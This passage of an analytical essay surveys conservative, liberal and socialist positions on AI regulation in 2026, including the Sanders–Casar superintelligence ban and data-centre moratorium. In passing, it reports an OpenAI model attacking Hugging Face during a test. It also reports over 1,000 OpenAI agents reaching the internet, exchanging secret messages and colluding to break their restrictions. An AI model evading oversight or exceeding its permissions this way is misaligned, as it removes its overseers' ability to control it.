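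In his first days in office, in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly after Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers during the industrial revolution. He said AI was bringing another industrial revolution, with new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Earlier that year, under Pope Francis, the Vatican had published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It argues that human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body and relationships, while AI only performs certain tasks.

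In a November 2025 message to AI developers, Leo wrote that innovation could be a way of taking part in God's creation, and asked them to practise "moral discernment" in their work. Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which Chronicles' *MAGA’s Transhumanist Tension* took as a sign of contempt for the moral questions. Leo's later encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, which warns of the dangers of AI and technology more generally, pleased many of the Skeptics, according to Nicastro.

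The policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published an evangelical statement of principles on AI in 2019. Its signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but denied that it could ever have the same worth as a human being or share in moral responsibility. In their view, people therefore could not blame a machine for their own decisions. More recent evangelical writing is often about politics. *The right’s looming war over AI*, published in the Christian magazine WORLD in September 2025, described a "gaping chasm" between social conservatives and the technology right. The Patriot Post (2026) drew on Scripture to argue that the fight over AI is about authority, meaning who decides what people may read and who runs the systems that govern work and war.

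The belief in human dignity gives firm answers to some questions. It counts against giving a lonely child an artificial friend in place of human company, even if the child likes it, and against letting software decide whom to kill. But it doesn't help people judge how likely AI is to escape human control. It can even reassure believers, since no machine can take away a worth that God gave. Religion doesn't lead to a single policy either. Peter Thiel also argues in Christian terms, but he fears a world government that promises safety from AI. Bannon says that AI's builders are "summoning the demon", language that Blaze Media thinks would make the Pope uncomfortable.

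### Can a classical liberal conserve?

Compact uses the work of Dean Ball, who considers himself both a classical liberal and a conservative, to argue that AI makes it very difficult to be both. Classical liberals want government to leave companies alone, partly because they fear tyranny. But many AI leaders expect their technology to put people permanently out of work. Some also expect the winner of the AI race to gain decisive power over the world, an outcome Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. Leaving those companies alone could therefore produce the tyranny classical liberals fear. Ball wrote that AI might one day perform many functions of the state. The idea intrigues him as a liberal, but he said the conservative in him distrusts "top-down projects to remake the world".

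Ball replied that he does not think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which nobody designed. Much of it happened to people without their consent, and it eventually made life better, though he admitted that a reasonable person at the time could have opposed it. This answers the charge that classical liberals are helping to build a world government, because no one is remaking the world from the top down if many companies and countries have strong AI.

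This answer is less persuasive to a traditionalist, because unplanned change can destroy an institution as completely as planned change. Ball could add that classical liberals also have institutions to conserve, including courts, property and limited government, and that the American constitution is a liberal inheritance. But that offers little to a conservative who mainly wants to preserve a town, a trade or a way of raising children.

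### Trump, his party and Vance

On 14 September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". In a post reproduced in sundance's *Vice President JD Vance Comments on AI Frontier Companies Requesting Govt Regulation* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026) reported that he also blamed a "SICK conspiracy". Boudreaux's *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (2026) quoted a post in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president with a high IQ.

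Trump's question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that the rules would help the largest laboratories. If the rules would bankrupt those companies, the companies are not asking for them out of self-interest. The remark about the president's IQ is also an odd one for a conservative to make. Constitutions limit officials because voters cannot count on them to be wise.

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax." Senator John Kennedy worried that AI systems could become like an independent species that would "no longer work for us", and Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually stay close to Trump,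 also disagreed with him. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, defended Trump by narrowing his claim, saying the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years.

The dozen dissenters were a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and Tillis was not running for re-election. But they included members of Nicastro's middle camp, which had usually followed the optimists. More Republicans agreed on the danger than on the remedy. Boudreaux found that most still worried more about overregulation, Johnson preferred a voluntary framework, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, expected a "light touch" law to be necessary eventually.

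Vance has tried to take a position between the camps. Early in September he told a Christian podcaster that he saw some "spiritual dark energy" around certain uses of AI (Axios, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, 2026). On 14 September he said that companies "begging the government to regulate them" seemed to him like a Trojan horse (Rupar, 2026). He rejected calls to slow AI down and said Americans "should not be scared" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). He also told the laboratories not to build a Frankenstein and then ask for regulation (Times of Oman, *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). Yet he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep America ahead of China (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, 2026).

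Someone can distrust the companies and want rules, because Congress could write rules that the companies dislike. But Hawley and Sacks could both accept Vance's description of good rules and still disagree about every clause. Farrell, in *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, saw the same tension in an earlier speech to technology investors, and took Vance's repeated denials that populists and technologists were in conflict as evidence that they were. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls the scepticism an act, and thinks it could be a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

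### The conservative case against alarm

Conservatives can distrust the technology industry without believing that AI will kill everyone. Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, both said in September that current law already covers dangerous AI products. Lind sees AI as many separate tools, used in medicine, commerce, communications and defence, and each of these fields has its own rules. He is not a libertarian, and he doubts that the industry can regulate itself, because self-regulation has mostly worked where the possible harm was small.

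Regulating by use makes sense for a medical chatbot, since a health regulator understands patients better than an AI department would. It works less well for a frontier model, which one company trains once and sells to hospitals, banks and armies. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before the model had any assigned use, so no medical or banking rule would have applied.

Other conservatives compare warnings about AI to earlier alarms. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* points to experts' poor record on the 2008 financial crisis and Covid, and to elite panics about printing and television. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* argues that climate campaigners kept setting dates for disaster and demanding power after the dates passed. Some of those dates were wrong, but the planet has warmed roughly as mainstream climate models projected, so a campaigner's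 bad forecast is a reason to check the underlying evidence rather than dismiss it.

Roger Bate develops the comparison with Covid more fully in the Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*. He argues that governments stop learning from mistakes when they act to prevent a catastrophe, because officials can describe a failure as a necessity, keep their reasons secret and justify present burdens by citing harms that have not happened. His argument is a good reason to give emergency rules for AI expiry dates and independent review, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Covid killed more than seven million people by official counts, and governments that had prepared for a pandemic had less need to improvise.

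## Liberals and progressives: rights, harms and public rules

Liberals, in the American sense, believe that markets need public rules because companies as well as governments can violate people's rights. A rental applicant rejected by a screening program did not choose the program, usually cannot find out how it works and may never learn that it made a mistake. Competition does not protect the applicant, because the landlord is the program's customer. Liberals therefore want companies to test their products and disclose what they do, under rules enforced by a government that answers to voters and courts.

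American drug law developed from this reasoning. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it for safety. Officials could seize the bottles only because the label called the medicine an "elixir", which meant that it contained alcohol, and it did not. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

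Liberals disagree about which harms of AI to address first and how much government should regulate. Scholars of AI ethics start with discrimination, surveillance and labour conditions. Supporters of frontier regulation want testing, disclosure and liability for the most capable models. "Abundance" liberals want government to build faster and worry that their own side's rules prevent this.

### The AI ethics position

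In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that identify a person's sex from a photograph misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. People in AI ethics conclude from such results that unreliable systems do the most damage to people who already face discrimination, and that the law can change the decisions by employers, police forces and software companies that lead to this damage.

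Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of language models, and later founded DAIR. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they objected that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted migrants under digital surveillance, gig workers and artists to have a say in the rules.

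The statement treats talk of apocalypse as a dangerous distraction, partly because it considers powerful digital minds imaginary. That view was easier to hold in 2023 than after an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face during a test. The statement's position on responsibility has held up better. It argues that describing AI as an independent agent hides the people who built it, and that they should be accountable. Someone who fears loss of control can agree, since OpenAI designed and ran the test that went wrong.

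### The TESCREAL argument

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published a paper about where the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) came from. They traced it to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

- transhumanism, which wants to enhance human beings with technology;
- extropianism, which wants to settle space and create new kinds of minds;
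- singularitarianism, which expects superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- cosmism, a close relative of extropianism;
- rationalism, a community that tries to reason better;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited their ideals from Anglo-American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper concludes that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, whose systems therefore harm marginalised groups and centralise power. It also concludes that talk of "safety" helps these builders escape accountability.

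In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. Engineers can test a program that detects tumours because they know what it should do. A system meant to do everything has no specification to test against, so Gebru and Torres would rather developers built systems with defined purposes.

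The main reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Although Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wants AI research to stop and Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, both assume that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

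Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. On this view, whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect that AI could cause extinction within 30 years, not on what they think about future generations. This is right for the probabilities that alarmed researchers usually give. A 10% chance of killing everyone now alive means 820 million expected deaths, which is enough to take the risk seriously without counting unborn people. A one-in-a-billion chance means about eight expected deaths, so only the value of future lives could make the risk a priority.

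An idea's history also cannot show whether a danger is real, though it is a good reason to ask whose interests the builders have in mind. The engineering argument is stronger because it does not depend on that history, and many safety researchers say something similar. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That puts Torres close to Yudkowsky on policy.

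### Do present and future harms compete?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of existential risk draws people's attention away from the harms AI already causes. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. Participants also worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

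This is good evidence about individuals, but legislating on two issues at once is harder for a committee than worrying about both is for a voter. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accepts the result but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at policy and public debate, and found that attention to current harms had not fallen as discussion of extinction increased, and in some cases had grown. It calls the distraction argument "largely unsupported". But that finding does not show how much attention current harms would have received without the discussion of extinction.

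The alignment and ethics camps disagree partly about values. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the alignment camp as mainly utilitarian, since it tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, while the ethics camp gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. They also disagree sharply about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but Bristow and colleagues found that they support many of the same policies.

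Several rules would serve both camps. Outside auditors with access to a model could check whether it discriminates and whether it helps people make weapons. A public register of incidents could record cases such as a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide or an agent evading its controls. Whistleblower protections help in either case, as does liability, at least where a company can pay for the damage.

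Other rules help only one camp, and the camps compete most directly when Congress bargains over preemption. If Congress agreed to require federal tests for frontier models only in exchange for broadly overriding state laws, people could lose protection against present harms while gaining it against future ones.

### Testing, disclosure and liability

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of harm by regulating uses and models separately. It bans some uses, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work, and sets conditions for others, such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Liability comes mostly from other laws, such as the EU's revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

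California's frontier law relies more on disclosure. Besides publishing their safety plans, developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. A liberal can defend these rules even against Friedrich Hayek's objection that regulators know too little, because the reports inform regulators. The weakness is that a company can publish a poor plan and follow it. Many liberals therefore also want independent evaluators, though by Gebru and Torres's engineering argument, evaluators may find a dangerous ability in a general-purpose model but cannot show that it has none.

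Some progressives think new rules are the wrong response. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote that the September warnings had caused a "mass panic" and asked why Congress could not use existing laws. They suspected that the companies had financial reasons to want a slowdown, and saw Dario Amodei's proposal to let the largest firms coordinate as the beginning of a cartel. This is a strong objection to letting companies set the pace among themselves, but a much weaker one to rules that Congress writes and a public agency enforces. The 1937 poisonings also show how little existing law may do about a new product.

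### Party families in Europe

The main party families in the European Parliament agreed that Europe should have an AI law and argued mostly about police powers. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the law together. In June 2023 Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position included a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. The centre-right European People's Party had wanted exceptions for finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks, but Parliament rejected its amendments. National governments then won similar exceptions in the negotiations, and Parliament passed the final law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

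Europe's parties divided over AI much as they had already divided over surveillance. The margins were far larger than any federal AI law would be likely to get in the United States.

### Abundance liberals

Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argued in their book *Abundance* (2025) that liberals have made it too hard to build housing, railways and clean power. Each environmental review, public hearing or right to sue protects someone, but together they let almost anyone stop a project. Klein and Thompson want fewer veto points and more state capacity, meaning enough staff and authority for the government to finish its projects.

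People who share these premises can still disagree about what to do about AI. One abundance liberal may welcome data centres because they give politicians a reason to approve power lines faster, while another may prefer to save scarce electricity for homes and factories. Klein and Thompson begin their book with a picture of 2050 in which AI has helped shorten the working week and people share the profits from AI. But in 2023 Klein had warned that society must either adapt to AI much faster or make an enforceable decision to slow it down.

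Their diagnosis also makes AI look less useful in the short run. If permits hold up a railway, an AI that designs better railways will not get it built sooner. An abundance liberal also has reason to be wary of an AI law with many goals, since Klein has criticised "everything-bagel liberalism", the habit of loading one project with every worthy goal. A bill that tested frontier models and also regulated wages, water use and hiring might do none of these well. An abundance liberal could more easily support a public body able to test models itself, because it is an example of state capacity.

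### Democrats in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft bill with two more sponsors from each party. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

A commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer rejected the draft the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the union federation AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) all opposed the draft's preemption of state laws. Opposition to preemption thus came from groups concerned with jobs, civil rights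 and catastrophic risk.

Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. According to a statement published by Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the preemption, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. But ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

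Other Democrats wanted much more than audits. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies.

Winsor (2026), in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, interviewed five Democratic strategists, who all said the party should confront the technology industry more aggressively. They said it was doing too little because of campaign money, timid leaders and old economic instincts. Winsor cites a Navigator poll in which 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of Big Tech, social media and AI. In the same poll, 65% agreed that AI executives belong to a "corrupt elite", but that question also described their products as harmful and addictive, so the result probably overstates the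 anger. One of the strategists, Alyssa Cass, had a stake in the argument because she had advised a candidate who ran on AI regulation.

Winsor's article appeared on 10 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Three days later Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said lawmakers must "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Stan counted 107 House Democrats who asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards (*Action, not vacation*, 2026). A researcher's warning may have influenced these Democrats more than the polls had.

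After Democrats won both houses in November, AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with AI's risks. His plan includes mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) faults Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work in private in 2023. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't distinguish fear of AI from anger about electricity bills.

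Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised both concerns in a letter to the two candidates, published on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He mentioned young people's job prospects, energy bills and farmers' water alongside the risk of a catastrophic incident. He asked for outside evaluation of AI systems and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

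Neither the compromisers nor the supporters of sweeping rules can easily get a law past President Trump. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) notes that overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year, or use their committees to question executives under oath. Any override would need many Republican votes, which gives Trahan's approach an advantage, but a bill that wins those votes by preempting state laws could lose the Democrats who rejected her first draft.

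## Socialists and labour: who owns AI

Socialists believe that the things people need to produce, such as land, factories and now computing power, should belong to the public or to the workers who use them. Liberals would mostly leave AI companies with their present owners and regulate what they do. Socialists think regulation comes too late, because the owners have already decided what to build and whom it will serve.

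### The ownership argument

The argument starts from the claim that owners decide what a technology is for. The historian David Noble gave a well-known example in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers could automate machine tools either by recording a skilled machinist's movements and playing them back, or by having office staff write the instructions. Noble argued that manufacturers chose written instructions partly to take control of the work away from machinists. Manufacturers also had a technical reason, since the US Air Force wanted aircraft parts too complex to cut by hand. So owners' interests can be one influence among others on a design.

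Socialists add that workers have bargaining power because employers need them. A strike costs an employer money only if nobody else can do the work. Bernie Sanders told the Senate in February 2026 that the goal of AI's leaders "is to replace workers" (Congressional Record, 2026). He cited OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

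Socialists conclude that private ownership of transformative AI would permanently concentrate wealth and political power. Rulers have often given ordinary people rights because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies and used machines as police would need much less from its citizens. Oil states offer a partial test. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time in a 2011 study and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so it may matter a great deal who controls the money when it first arrives.

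The claim that the change is permanent is the hardest part to defend. As long as elections work, a majority can tax AI companies or take them over. Competition might also keep any one company from getting very rich, although socialists reply that the profits would then go to whoever owns the chips, power plants and land. To establish that the change is irreversible, socialists need to show that owners could use their wealth to disable elections before voters acted.

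Libertarians object that public ownership also concentrates power, but in the state. Many socialists therefore prefer cooperatives or a fund in which every citizen has a share. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares but does not manage the companies. A fund run this way lets managers decide what AI is used for, so it addresses inequality of wealth much better than inequality of power.

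Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the largest AI companies could address both, because half the shares would carry half the votes. At today's values, the dividend would be small. Half of an $800 billion company is worth about $1,180 per American, and a 5% annual return on that would be $59. The dividend would become important only if AI companies earned a large part of the national income, as socialists fear they will.

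### How automation changes the labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to owners as profit, rent and interest. Whether AI lowers the labour share depends on whether it helps workers do their tasks or does the tasks for them.

In a hypothetical economy with an income of $100, customers always spend a tenth of their money on each of ten tasks. People do six tasks and machines do four, so workers receive $60. If AI raises total income to $150 by making people better at their six tasks, workers still receive 60% of the income. If it raises income to $150 by taking over three of those tasks, they receive 30%.

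| | Total income | Workers' pay | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $60 | $40 | 60% |
| AI assists workers | $150 | $90 | $60 | 60% |
| AI replaces workers in three tasks | $150 | $45 | $105 | 30% |

The economy grows equally in both cases, but replacement cuts total pay by a quarter. If the labour share falls from s to s′, total pay rises only when income grows by a factor of more than s/s′. Income would have to more than double in this example, and grow more than sixfold if people kept only one of their six tasks.

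The result depends on customers spending a fixed share on each task. If AI instead made its three new tasks so cheap that they took only 6% of spending, and customers spent the savings on the tasks people still did, the labour share would be 54% and pay would rise to $81. Economists who expect AI to raise wages often have a case like this in mind. Wages rise in this case only if valuable work remains that machines cannot do, and a company that built the system described in OpenAI's charter would leave little work of that kind.

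The historical record gives socialists some support. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, 2014) found that workers' share of corporate income fell by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012, and attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper capital goods, such as computers. But Matthew Rognlie showed in 2015 that much of the long-run rise in capital's share of income came from housing, so landlords gained as well as the owners of machines.

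### Two socialist futures

Aaron Bastani, a British journalist who co-founded Novara Media, welcomes automation. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he argues that humanity is entering a third great disruption, after farming and the industrial revolution. Digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, solar power keeps getting cheaper, and machines can do more and more of the work. Companies cannot profit from goods that are nearly free, so they use patents and monopolies to keep them scarce. Under common ownership, everyone could have these goods and work much less. He would begin with free public services such as housing, transport and health care, and with city governments that buy from local cooperatives.

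Degrowth advocates doubt that the planet has the resources for the abundance Bastani envisions. His first steps, such as a city buying its school meals from a cooperative, would also leave the most important machines with their present owners, because no cooperative can afford to train a frontier model.

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff reject this optimism in *Inhuman Power* (2019). They see AI on its present course as capital's ultimate weapon against workers. Many Marxists have believed that capitalism could not survive full automation, because in Marx's theory only human labour creates value. The three scholars answer that a sufficiently general AI might take the worker's place, and capitalism could continue without people. Nick Land predicted something similar in the 1990s and welcomed it. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors think only a communist revolution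 could prevent this outcome, and want workers to resist AI in the meantime.

Both books oppose private ownership, but they disagree about whether AI would be good under a different owner. The answer probably depends on the system. Software that times a warehouse worker's every movement would be of little use in a warehouse run by its workers, while a model that designs medicines would be useful under any owner. Neither book has a good answer for an AI that nobody can control. Bastani assumes that machines will do what the public wants, and revolutionaries who seized such an AI would be unable to control it too.

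### Chinese party doctrine

The Chinese Communist Party treats AI as a productive force, Marx's term for the tools, skills and knowledge with which a society produces. Marx thought socialism needs highly developed productive forces, so the party considers building AI quickly a socialist task. Since 2023 Xi Jinping has promoted "new quality productive forces", meaning growth through advanced technology. The party lets private companies such as Alibaba own AI because it says China is still in the primary stage of socialism, but they must follow the party's direction. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says AI must always remain under human control. In practice this largely means control by the party, because Chinese workers cannot form independent unions. Workers do have some legal protection. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a ruling that a company had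 unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker because AI had taken over the job.

### Hype or danger?

Western socialists disagree about existential risk. Many consider talk of it industry hype, because a company that says its product might conquer the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. The writer Cory Doctorow adds that AI can threaten a job even if it can't do it, since a salesman only has to convince the boss that it can. On this view, frightening predictions also weaken workers, who may accept lower pay if they expect a machine to replace them.

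Other socialists think the profit motive makes the danger worse. Garrison Lovely argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin in 2024 that companies under competitive pressure will build systems they cannot control. Senator Bernie Sanders agrees. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office dated 3 September 2026, he said the future of humanity could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The release describes an incident in July in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous, and Sanders thinks the companies have not acted on any of them.

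The hype theory explains some executives' speeches but not everything insiders say. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the most likely result of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Scholz supports Sanders's ban and is asking Congress to prohibit his employer's most ambitious project, so his warning is unlikely to be an attempt to promote it.

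Sanders's explanation is also incomplete. He has warned of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but the Soviet state owned Chernobyl. Public ownership would remove the profit motive, yet a public laboratory might still race against other countries and hide its mistakes.

### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the Senate on 25 March 2026, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his House partner. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) called it the first bill of its kind. Sanders told reporters he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes under way, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

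The bill would stop companies from building new AI data centres or upgrading old ones. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that did all of the following and expressly lifted it:

- required federal approval of AI products before release;
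- prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared the companies' wealth with the public;
- ensured that new data centres did not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- gave affected communities the power to reject them;
- required union jobs at prevailing wages.

The moratorium is a way to bargain over who owns AI by controlling the construction of data centres. Companies that wanted more computing power would have a reason to support sharing their profits. But no government has fully prevented technology from displacing workers, so Congress could probably never meet the conditions literally. It could still vote to end the moratorium without meeting them, and the conditions would then serve as a list of demands. Existing data centres could keep running, which would give the companies that had them an advantage over newcomers.

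Sanders anticipated the objection that companies would build abroad, so he proposed a ban on exporting AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet all of his conditions, so the United States would stop selling AI chips to nearly every country, including its allies, and Chinese chipmakers would gain customers.

The bill's evidence also has a weakness, since its findings rely heavily on predictions by executives and billionaires. Jim Farley of Ford, for example, expects AI to eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. Socialists who distrust such people's claims about existential risk have equal reason to distrust their claims about jobs. An October 2025 report by Sanders's committee staff, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, estimated that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, but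 the staff used ChatGPT to judge which jobs AI could do.

### The superintelligence ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The sponsors narrowed their main definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. The early *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced bill covers only systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The bill keeps the separate ban on systems able to destroy or disempower humanity.

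The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The maximum prison sentence would be 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of their charter.

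Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The objection concerns a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor" traits, which the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits the bill lists. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, as well as hacking, deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying the system's own functions.

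The text supports Schlangen on this point. The sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the ability to automate research, which the sponsors say current models have, is enough to trigger the ban.

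Read literally, the list also covers much weaker systems. Pluribus, a 2019 poker program trained with less than $150 worth of computing, has the capacity to deceive humans, since it beat professional players partly by bluffing. Casar correctly said the bill would not pause all AI, because the pause applies only to very large models. But the ban on precursors, as Schlangen quotes it, has no size limit. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

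Schlangen also makes a broader but weaker complaint, that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Governments restrict explosives and plutonium for the same reason. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a forum essay that predates the bill, likewise argues that a ban must target dangerous precursors instead of outcomes. But it also calls for clear thresholds, and cites nuclear treaties that prohibited specific things. Sanders and Casar followed the advice about precursors but not about thresholds. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, so the words "could lead to" might also get the clause struck down.

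The sponsors could fix this by naming a test and a score for each trait, and by exempting systems below a certain size. Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The new bill would need to define that term, which Schlangen found appears once in the present bill, without a definition.

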